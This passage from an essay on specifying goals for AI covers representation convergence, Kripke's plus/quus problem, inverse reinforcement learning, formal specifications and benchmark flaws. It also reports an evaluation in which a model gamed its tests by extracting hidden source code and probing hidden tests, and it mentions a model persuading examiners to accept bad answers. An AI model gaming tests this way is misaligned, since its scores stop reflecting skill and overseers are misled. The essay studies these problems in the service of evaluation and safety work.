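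*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the diamond example. It compares 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the positions of atoms in space and others only a line of text that encodes a molecule, yet their representations were substantially alike. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best.

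That pattern held for materials similar to those in the training data. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested large molecules unlike anything most of the models had trained on, nearly all the representations became alike in a different way, by losing the information that distinguishes one molecule from another. Models can therefore agree because they are missing the same information, so their agreement doesn't prove that they have found something real. This matters for a machine that transforms the world, because it will keep encountering things unlike its training data.

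These studies disagree partly because they set different standards for a match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, put the standards in a single order and argue that the results conflict because the studies use standards at different points in that order. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

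All of this research compares whole sets of representations, whereas a builder needs one concept to match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't settle what a representation is about. Two models could agree perfectly because both group diamonds with cubic zirconia, a common imitation, and neither would have a concept that applied only to diamond. Causal theories of reference face the same difficulty, since a word has many causes and the theory has to determine which of them the word refers to.

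### Having the concept and having the goal

A current chatbot can define diamond, explain why carbon-14 counts as carbon, and point out what is wrong with the classical-atom agent's reasoning, even though nobody had to write it a definition in terms of quarks. This may suggest a simpler solution to the whole problem, in which the builders just tell such a system to make diamonds.

This reply is a strong answer to the worry that machines will lack human concepts, and it supports the commenter who thought that learning would replace hand-made models. But knowing what a word means is different from pursuing what it refers to. Yudkowsky's Clippy knows which outcomes are better and makes paperclips anyway. Similarly, a language model's concept of diamond helps it predict and write text about diamonds, but doesn't by itself make the model pursue them.

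In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) provide some evidence that information can be present in a model without having much effect on its answers. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models from eight families. In the earlier layers, before a simple test could predict whether a model's answer would be right, the average CKA score between models was 0.875. In the later layers it was 0.274. A test trained on one model's internal state to predict whether that model would answer correctly also worked on other models 66% of the time. But when they removed the information the test relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed.

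These results are suggestive at best. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models shared little information to begin with about whether they would be right, and they may not need that information to answer. The high score in the early layers is hard to interpret because untrained models were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang used CKA without the correction that Gröger and colleagues recommend, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since their comparison of nearest neighbours also found untrained models more alike.

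To turn a concept into a goal, the builders have to connect it to the part of the system that chooses actions. They could reward the system whenever an inspector reports a diamond, but "whatever makes the inspector report a diamond" fits that training equally well, which is the webcam problem again. Or they could find the internal variable that represents diamonds and have the system choose the actions that raise it most. But that variable may distinguish diamonds from glass in every photograph given to the system and still respond more strongly to some strange object that is not a diamond. A system searching for the highest possible value is much more likely to find such an object than someone testing the variable on ordinary stones.

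## Giving examples or behaviour in place of axioms

People turn to examples when nobody can write the axioms. Children learn what "fair" means from many cases, usually without hearing a definition, and an inspector who rewards a machine for every diamond is teaching it the same way. The inspector's cases fit more than one rule, though. More cases would exclude some rival rules, but it isn't obvious that they would exclude all the rivals that matter.

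### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke asks what makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus". Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which *Meaning and Rule-Following*, an online introduction to the problem, defines like this:

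- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

If the sceptic is right, the answer to 68 + 57 that fits your past use of "plus" is 5. Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. A teacher who tells you that 68 + 57 is 125 rules out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition at 1,000. However many examples you have seen, some rule fits them all and departs from addition just above the largest number in them.

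A general axiom can exclude rules like quus that fit all the examples given. The equation x + Sy = S(x + y), from first-order arithmetic, requires 1 + 57 to be the successor of 1 + 56, and so to equal 58. But 1 quus 57 is 5, so quus violates the equation. The sceptic will then ask what you have always meant by "successor", which leads back to the doubts about reinterpreting a whole language.

You would have answered 125 if anyone had asked, but that doesn't settle that you mean plus, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 115. If dispositions settled what people meant, 115 would be the correct answer for that person, and nobody could make a systematic mistake in arithmetic.

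The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke presents the sceptic's argument without endorsing it. Someone teaching by example doesn't have to answer the argument, because they can take for granted that they mean something by their words and ask only how a pupil could work out what it is.

A pupil who prefers simple rules will choose plus, because describing quus means describing plus and then adding an exception. One standard method halves a rule's starting probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. If the exception takes 20 bits, quus starts out about a million times less probable than plus. Both rules fit every sum so far, so the ratio stays the same until somebody tries a number large enough for the rules to give different answers.

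This preference explains how a few examples can teach a rule with infinitely many cases. However, the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a basic word for quus and none for plus, plus would take longer to describe. The simplest rule may not be the one the teacher means, either. A bus company that adds up a passenger's fares but never charges more than £8 a day uses a rule much like quus. A passenger who has never spent £8 in a day has seen only addition. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, someone learning fairness from examples should expect many exceptions of this kind.

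### Inferring what somebody wants

A system can also learn from what people do. In *reinforcement learning*, a program searches for the behaviour that scores highest under a given *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that a person is pursuing some reward function and tries to infer it from their behaviour. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data determine it, either exactly or up to a stated class of harmless changes, much as categorical axioms determine a structure up to isomorphism.

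*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. One of them gives every step a reward of 0. Under this reward no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* observes, the zero reward is always a possible solution. To exclude it, Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This assumes that people strongly prefer what they do, but someone who always takes the left-hand path out of habit may not care which path they take.

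Other rivals are harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a way of changing a reward function known as *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to another state s′:

- γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount*, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose Mia is either at home (state A) or in the library (state B), and every hour she either stays or walks to the other place. The discount is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for home and 10 for the library. Walking to the library then adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, staying there adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and walking home adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

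| What Mia does | Library reward | Added by shaping | Walk reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walks to the library | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stays in the library | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Walks home | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under the library reward, Mia enjoys the library twice as much as home and doesn't mind walking. Under the walk reward, she likes the two places equally, loves walking to the library and hates walking home. Her preferences are very different, but she should behave the same way under both. If she starts at home, both rewards make staying there for ever worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and going to the library and staying there worth 18. If she starts in the library, staying is worth 20 under the library reward, and going home and coming straight back is worth 16.2. Under the walk reward, these are worth 10 and 6.2. Everything she can do from the library is worth exactly 10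 less, so staying is still best.

This is because the potentials cancel along any path. Each step adds the potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it, leaving only the potential of the starting state. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, proves that every action available in a state loses the same amount.

Ng and colleagues also prove that no other addition is safe in every environment. Suppose Mia gained 9 for each walk to the library but lost nothing for staying or leaving. Going to the library and staying would be worth 27, but walking back and forth all day would be worth about 47. They trace some well-known failures of reward design to additions that do not come from a potential.

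Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of the reward function remains undetermined when an agent chooses better actions more often but not always. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. An observer can learn only n × (k − 1) numbers from the agent's behaviour, because the frequencies of the actions in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Mia's reward function has four numbers, and an observer can learn two, how often she leaves home and how often she leaves the library. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

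### When the leftover freedom matters

Somebody who only wants to help Mia spend her day well can use either reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Missing information is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to your question.

The same data can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. Suppose a friend can choose where Mia's day begins. Under the library reward, starting in the library is worth 20 and starting at home is worth 18, so the friend should start her in the library. Under the walk reward, starting in the library is worth only 10, so the friend should leave her at home.

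The problem can be worse in a new environment. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea or coffee at random, with equal chances, and we learn from a man's behaviour that pressing the button is worth 5 to him on average. He may value each drink at 5, or tea at 10 and coffee at 0, or the reverse. If the owner installs a machine that gives only tea, a press may be worth 5, 10 or 0 to him. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. Whatever average values we choose for the actions that have different effects in the new environment, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives those actions those values.

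The theorem requires that rewards can depend on what an action leads to, as the man's do. It shows only that bad rewards fit the data, not that a learning system would choose one. A system that prefers simple rewards might guess 5 for each drink, which would be wrong if the man hates coffee.

A change of environment can also supply the missing information. Suppose Mia becomes impatient and her discount falls to 0.4. The shaping no longer cancels, because it was calculated for a discount of 0.9. Under the library reward, staying at home is now worth 1.67 and going to the library 1.33, so she should stay at home. Under the walk reward, going to the library is worth 9.67, so she should still go. Her choice on a single day would therefore show which reward is hers.

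Cao and colleagues prove that, for their slightly random agents, behaviour in two suitably different environments, or under two suitably different discounts, determines the reward function up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. The observer has to know both discounts and how random the agent is, and the reward function must be the same in both cases. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in measuring the behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward.

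### Preferences and mistakes

These results assume that the observer knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

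Suppose Leo buys a lottery ticket every week. The table lists five explanations, the last four of which follow constructions in the paper.

| Explanation | What Leo wants | How Leo chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More money | Fairly sensibly, but he overestimates small chances |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He would do the same whatever he wanted |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what he does | He always takes the best option |
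| Perfectly perverse | Not to do what he does | He always takes the worst option |
| Reversed | Less money | He acts as an ordinary person with the opposite wants would |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing Leo in new environments, which worked for Mia, can't distinguish between them. The practical difference is still large, because an assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would try to make Leo poorer.

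Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate all of Leo's behaviour. The indifferent, perfectly rational and perfectly perverse explanations contain little else, so no explanation can be much simpler than these. The reversed explanation is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the ordinary one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the ordinary explanation is more complex than the three simplest ones. It has to specify how large each of Leo's mistakes is, which can require very intricate detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to state the size of this effect for each person and each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake,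 and may change their minds. As with quus, the argument depends on a reasonable choice of language, since somebody could invent one in which the ordinary explanation had the shortest description.

This is a strong argument against relying on behaviour and simplicity alone, but people use more than these to distinguish one another's wants from their mistakes. They do so constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible, which they cannot have derived from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually regret their mistakes and seldom regret anything else. Under this assumption, if Leo regrets a few of his choices, we can rule out the four strange explanations, in which he makes either no mistakes or almost nothing but mistakes. But the assumption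 has to come from outside the data, because Leo's expressions of regret are also behaviour, which all five explanations predict.

An incorrect assumption about how preferences produce behaviour can do more damage than no assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this difficulty separately from ambiguity, because the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is very complex and any model of it is likely to be wrong somewhere. Suppose a system assumes that people choose what they prefer, apart from random slips. It observes Ann, who wants to give up smoking but accepts nine out of ten cigarettes she is offered. Under the system's assumption, the data determine a single answer, that Ann prefers to smoke. This answer is wrong, and more observations of the same behaviour only make the system more confident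 in it.

### What comparisons teach a language model

Chatbot developers often use comparisons to train language models. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, a program fits a score to their choices, and the developers train the model to give answers with high scores. The usual formula allows for random mistakes and assumes that people make fewer of them when the difference in score is large. In the simplest version, people choose an answer that is 1 point better 73% of the time, 2 points better 88% of the time, and 3 points better 95% of the time.

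Skalse and colleagues prove that people who slip in this way can reveal more than people who never slip, because the frequency of slips measures how far apart two options are. Unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of every length fully identify the reward function for everything that can happen. Infallible people reveal only the order of the options, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A patient may rank recovery above their present condition and their present condition above death, but this ranking does not determine whether they should accept an operation that kills one patient in twenty. Fallible people lose their advantage if their slips don't follow the assumed formula.

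Comparisons of chatbot answers reveal less than this, because people normally compare answers to the same question. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to one question changes none of the comparisons, so each question's scores can be shifted by a different amount. This is harmless when the model only has to choose between answers to the same question, but it matters if somebody uses the scores to find out which of two conversations went worse.

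The formula also can't distinguish slips from disagreement. Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose a blunt answer over a gentle one. They might all slightly prefer bluntness and often slip, or 60 might firmly prefer bluntness and 40 gentleness. The formula gives the blunt answer the same advantage of about 0.4 points in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish the cases, because about 52% of them would repeat their choice if they share one preference and slip at random, while all of them would if their preferences are firm.

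Asking people again doesn't separate their preferences from their mistakes. If they keep choosing a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, they may value confidence, or they may not have noticed the error. The developers could tell them which answer is wrong and let them choose again, but this assumes that informed choices are a better guide to what people want. That assumption is very reasonable, but it is normative and can't be inferred from the original choices.

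### Concepts learned from text

A language model is trained on text about lotteries, regret and fairness long before anyone shows it a comparison. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that it therefore already grasps morality, and that training it on human ratings may do more harm than good. Their argument is philosophical, with no experiments, but the critics who pointed to GPT-4's judgements of everyday moral cases had evidence for a similar view.

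Pock and colleagues hold that values are social objects. A child learns what "fair" means by absorbing a society's norms about behaviour, effort and reward, and the word comes to stand for all these connections. A language model absorbs such connections from a vast amount of text. Pock and colleagues argue that language matters more for values than any other source, so a model's lack of a body is not a great handicap. A model trained on enough representative text would contain the concept of fairness, including its history and the conflicts over it.

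If they are right, developers only have to direct the model to the concept of fairness it already has. Pock and colleagues see some promise in *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model improves its own answers by following a short list of written principles. The principle "be fair" contains very little information, but the model can interpret it using everything it has learned about the word. This is an advantage over examples alone. A hundred equal divisions of found pies also fit a quus-like rule that gives the hundred-and-first pie to the tallest person. Describing the divisions as "fair" makes that rule very unlikely, because hardly anyone uses the word that way.

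But the word could still mean any of the three functions that gave the same answer for Yancy's found pie, because people have defended equal shares, shares according to hunger and shares according to work. Pock and colleagues welcome this variety. They think a unified account of any value is unattainable, and that training on ratings replaces a society's many moral views with those of the people doing the training. They accept that practical uses require some narrowing. A machine that divides a pie has to settle on one division, and if the concept permits several, the developers' principles or the raters' choices will determine which one it uses.

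Pock and colleagues' view also makes it hard to explain how a model could be wrong. They imagine a model whose output says there is nothing objectionable about helping a friend spread fake news. Instead of correcting it immediately, they suggest, we might treat the verdict as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society. Sometimes it will be, but if every verdict counted as evidence of some outlook, the model could not make a moral mistake, just as a person whose dispositions defined "plus" could not make an arithmetical one. They do allow for a different error, in which a model misrepresents society because its training text is too limited. Cultures with strong oral traditions, for example, may hardly appear in it.

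Text offers evidence that observing Leo at the ticket counter does not, because people who write about each other's mistakes in novels, advice columns and court judgments distinguish what somebody wanted from what that person did. A language model can therefore learn people's normative assumptions as facts about how people judge. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the fact that most people consider Leo's ticket a mistake doesn't settle whether an assistant should side with them against him. The developers have to decide that. They may be able to state their decision in a sentence, such as "rely on people's ordinary judgements about what is a mistake", but they also have to specify whose judgements count when people disagree.

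## Testing whether a finished specification says what was meant

Developers who write down a rule such as "rely on people's ordinary judgements about what is a mistake" must then check whether it captures what they meant. Programmers face the same problem whenever they specify a program, and they often succeed. The words in their specifications, such as "list" and "greater than", already have exact meanings in the programming language. In this way programmers are like Lewis's detective, who added one name to a vocabulary his listeners understood. People who see a program's output also tend to agree about whether it is what they wanted.

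### Sorting a list

Suppose we want a program that sorts whole numbers, and we specify only that the output must be in order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order. A *verifier*, which checks that a program meets its specification on every possible input, would accept this program.

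We can exclude the empty list by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but "the same items" is ambiguous. The table shows how four specifications apply to the list 3, 1, 3.

| Specification | Empty list | 1, 3 | 3, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| In order, and any number in one list is also in the other | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
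| In order, and every number occurs equally often in both lists | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Each number larger than the one before, and every number occurs equally often in both lists | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The third specification leaves exactly one correct output for every list. The smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. Swapping two equal numbers doesn't change the list. Many different programs produce this output, some much faster than others, so a writer who cares about speed has to add a speed requirement. The fourth specification looks almost the same as the third, but no program can meet it, because some lists contain repeated numbers.

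Suppose the list contains staff records, and we want them in order of surname. Joan, Omar and Lily are all called Smith, and nobody else shares a surname. The Smiths can appear in six different orders, so six outputs satisfy the specification. If we add that people with the same surname must stay in the order they had in the input, only one output remains. Ordering them by first name instead also leaves only one, but it may be a different one. As with the axioms for numbers, a specification can allow only one answer and that answer can still be wrong. If the office doesn't care how the Smiths are arranged, the specification can allow all six outputs.

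### Bad results that pass and good results that fail

The table illustrates the most direct check, which is to look for a bad result that meets the specification or a good one that doesn't. Finding either proves the specification is faulty. Finding neither is weaker evidence that it is sound, because the person or program may not have come up with the case that would reveal a fault.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines the two faults by comparison with a human-checked reference specification. A new specification is *sound* if every program that meets it also meets the reference, and *complete* if every program that meets the reference also meets the new one. "In order" is complete but not sound. The fourth specification in the table is sound, because no program meets it, but it isn't complete.

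One example from Ye and colleagues is a program that deletes the item at a given position in a list. In a list of five items, the valid positions are 0 to 4, counting from 0. A specification that covers only positions 0 to 3 accepts programs that go wrong on the last item. One that also covers position 5 can reject correct programs, because there is nothing at position 5 to delete. Deleting the item at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. Ye and colleagues alter this answer slightly, for example to [1, 2, 4] or [1, 2, 4, 4], and check that the specification rejects each altered version.

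Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses measuring a specification by the share of altered outputs it rejects. The first specification in the table rejects one of the three wrong outputs, the second rejects two, and the other two reject all three. The impossible specification is one of the two with a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside tests with correct outputs. Lahiri adds that the altered outputs should reflect mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

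Known cases can also reveal something the writer has not yet decided. Someone who has to give the correct order for the three Smiths may realise that they never thought about ties. But a finite set of cases cannot exclude a specification that goes wrong only on lists longer than those tested, just as no finite set of sums could exclude every version of quus.

### Comparing one text with another

Another check is to have two people write specifications independently and then try to prove the two specifications equivalent. If the attempt turns up an output that only one specification allows, the writers can examine it and decide which specification is wrong. A successful proof rules out mistakes that only one writer made, but not mistakes they share, which are quite likely if both worked from the same ambiguous request.

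An equivalence proof can also be vacuous. If two specifications count as equivalent when any program meeting either one on every input also meets the other, then any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent. The impossible sorting specification is equivalent, in this sense, to one that requires a number larger than itself. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found two proofs of this kind and suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or giving a program that meets each one.

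A third check compares the specification with the original request. In claimcheck, a tool that Amster and colleagues built, one language model translates the formal specification into English without seeing the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. For example, a specification for removing the front item of a list used the wrong range of positions, so it required the program to remove the last item instead. The second model detected the mismatch from the first model's translation. The verifier had reported no error because the program also removed the last item, as the specification required.

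Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model that saw the request and the specification together scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or between 83.0% and 88.9% when it also had a list of harmless rewordings and common errors. Letting the second model also see the formal specification made the results worse, probably because a reader who knows the request tends to read it into the specification. But most of the faults were small, deliberate alterations to correct texts, and real misunderstandings may be harder to detect.

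All these methods compare a specification with examples or with another text. If the request itself was wrong, a faithful specification of it will pass. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and even users may need to see several outputs before they know what they want.

### Specifications that language models write

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. In 2025 the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct program for 72.6% of the tasks, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and proved that a program met its specification for 4.9%. The 52.3% includes some specifications that passed every test but were never proved correct.

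*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for 161 tasks. A model reads an English description, writes a specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a reference specification that it cannot see until the proof stage. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. The best systems of 2025 completed both stages for one task.

Sosso and colleagues repeated the exercise with three newer systems and more generous tools and time limits. The best system completed both stages for 59 tasks. When they examined the failures, they found that the reference specifications were often at fault. Of the 161 references, 80 were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's builders reviewed and accepted every one of these findings. The builders had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it.

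Most of the errors came from expressing the idea in Lean. In 15 tasks, the writer used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest number" becomes "the list is not empty, and the output is its largest number", which is impossible to meet when the input is an empty list. In another 12 tasks, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than intended. Writing a program and proving it correct exposed only about half of the faulty references, because a program can often meet a specification that is too weak.

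Another 13 references were sound, but the English description had other defensible readings, often about inputs at the edge of what the task covered. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system, produced an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks over several attempts, but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues then asked it to list all admissible readings of 105 descriptions. It produced 290 candidates, and only 15 matched. These results suggest that current models are much better at writing specifications than the benchmark's scores imply. However, the 159 figure depends on the system's own judgement of what counted as valid, which Sosso and colleagues checked by inspecting its work.

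Results for other languages are less encouraging. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on specifications for C programs, some with deliberate faults. A good specification should make the verifier reject a faulty program. GPT-5.5's specifications led to the most rejections, but only about a third of these specifications were correct, and many rejections had nothing to do with the fault. The stronger model was much better at writing specifications that the software could read, but only slightly better at capturing the requirement.

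*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. With the best of four prompting methods, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%) passed an automatic check. No attempts passed with the other three methods, partly because of technical problems such as missing files. Results from smaller open models may also be a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

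### Tests that were too strict

Developers of AI models also write specifications for judging the models, and these go wrong in both directions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real request to fix or improve a piece of software. A model changes the code without seeing the tests and succeeds if every test passes, so the tests act as the specification of a correct fix. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to choose these 500.

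OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One task was to make a program's diagrams show certain information about types. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked work that the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.

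These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI audited only tasks that had been difficult for a model. Every model OpenAI examined had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions, and a model that has memorized the original solution can supply a name that nobody could work out from the description. Overly strict tests may therefore measure memory more than skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

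### A test that a model could game

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble with solutions that passed but shouldn't have. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests.

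METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Its estimate depends enormously on how it treats these attempts:

- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts, it is about 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400.

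METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its usual practice of counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring skill, but it means that passing the tests is no longer enough. Somebody also has to detect the cheating and decide which strategies were within "the expected limits", a phrase much less precise than a test. Stricter tests would not be an easy solution, since they might reject honest solutions, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

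### Specifying only what must not happen

A specification doesn't have to single out the right behaviour if it can rule out the dangerous kinds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around this idea. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
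- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the safety specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a hospital pump must never deliver more than 5 mg of a painkiller in an hour. Many dosing schedules meet this limit, and the hospital doesn't have to specify which is best. A pump that delivers nothing also meets it, as the empty list met the first sorting specification. That is acceptable if a nurse can take over, but a patient who depends on the drug also needs a minimum dose. Specifying only what must not happen therefore works best when it is safe for the machine to do nothing.

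For more general systems, Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause a person harm. They acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally in general, although researchers have proposed definitions. They suggest defining harm separately for each context where possible, or using several safety specifications at once. Several specifications can cover one another's gaps, but not a kind of harm that all of them omit.

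Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because the builders still have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent their time identifying particular threats.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the claims in it are true. A model might include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. If this claim is correct, any guarantee that relies only on the limit is safe. This is a good reply about the world model, but it doesn't help with the specification, because somebody still has to know which temperatures are harmful. One commenter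 on Ammann's post finds it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. Another asks how to write a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies in the same discussion with an example about machines that make DNA. A biological safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a *gatekeeper*, a simple device between the AI system and the machine, would block all others. The list is finite, so the gatekeeper can apply it exactly. This would work even if Young were right that nobody can specify harm completely, because the gatekeeper doesn't have to determine which sequences are dangerous.

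The people on the board still have to judge which DNA sequences are harmless before the machine acts. Their list will also exclude many harmless sequences they haven't considered, and scientists will have to wait for permission to use them. That restriction seems reasonable for DNA, where one mistake could be disastrous, but it would be much too strict for a general assistant that answers millions of different requests. One commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work such methods could cover.

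*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing complete certainty, but only under stated assumptions. It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* expresses extreme scepticism that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

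The case for narrow limits in computer security is stronger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that formal verification cannot remove every risk but will probably protect a substantial share of vulnerable components. It also says that AI systems that write code will probably make verification practical enough for much wider use. A suitable limit might be that no program a model controls can read the files containing a test's answers. Builders could state this exactly without defining cheating, and it would have blocked at least one of the methods that METR observed. It would not stop a model from persuading a human examiner to accept a bad answer. To prevent that, builders would have to specify which kinds of persuasion are unacceptable.
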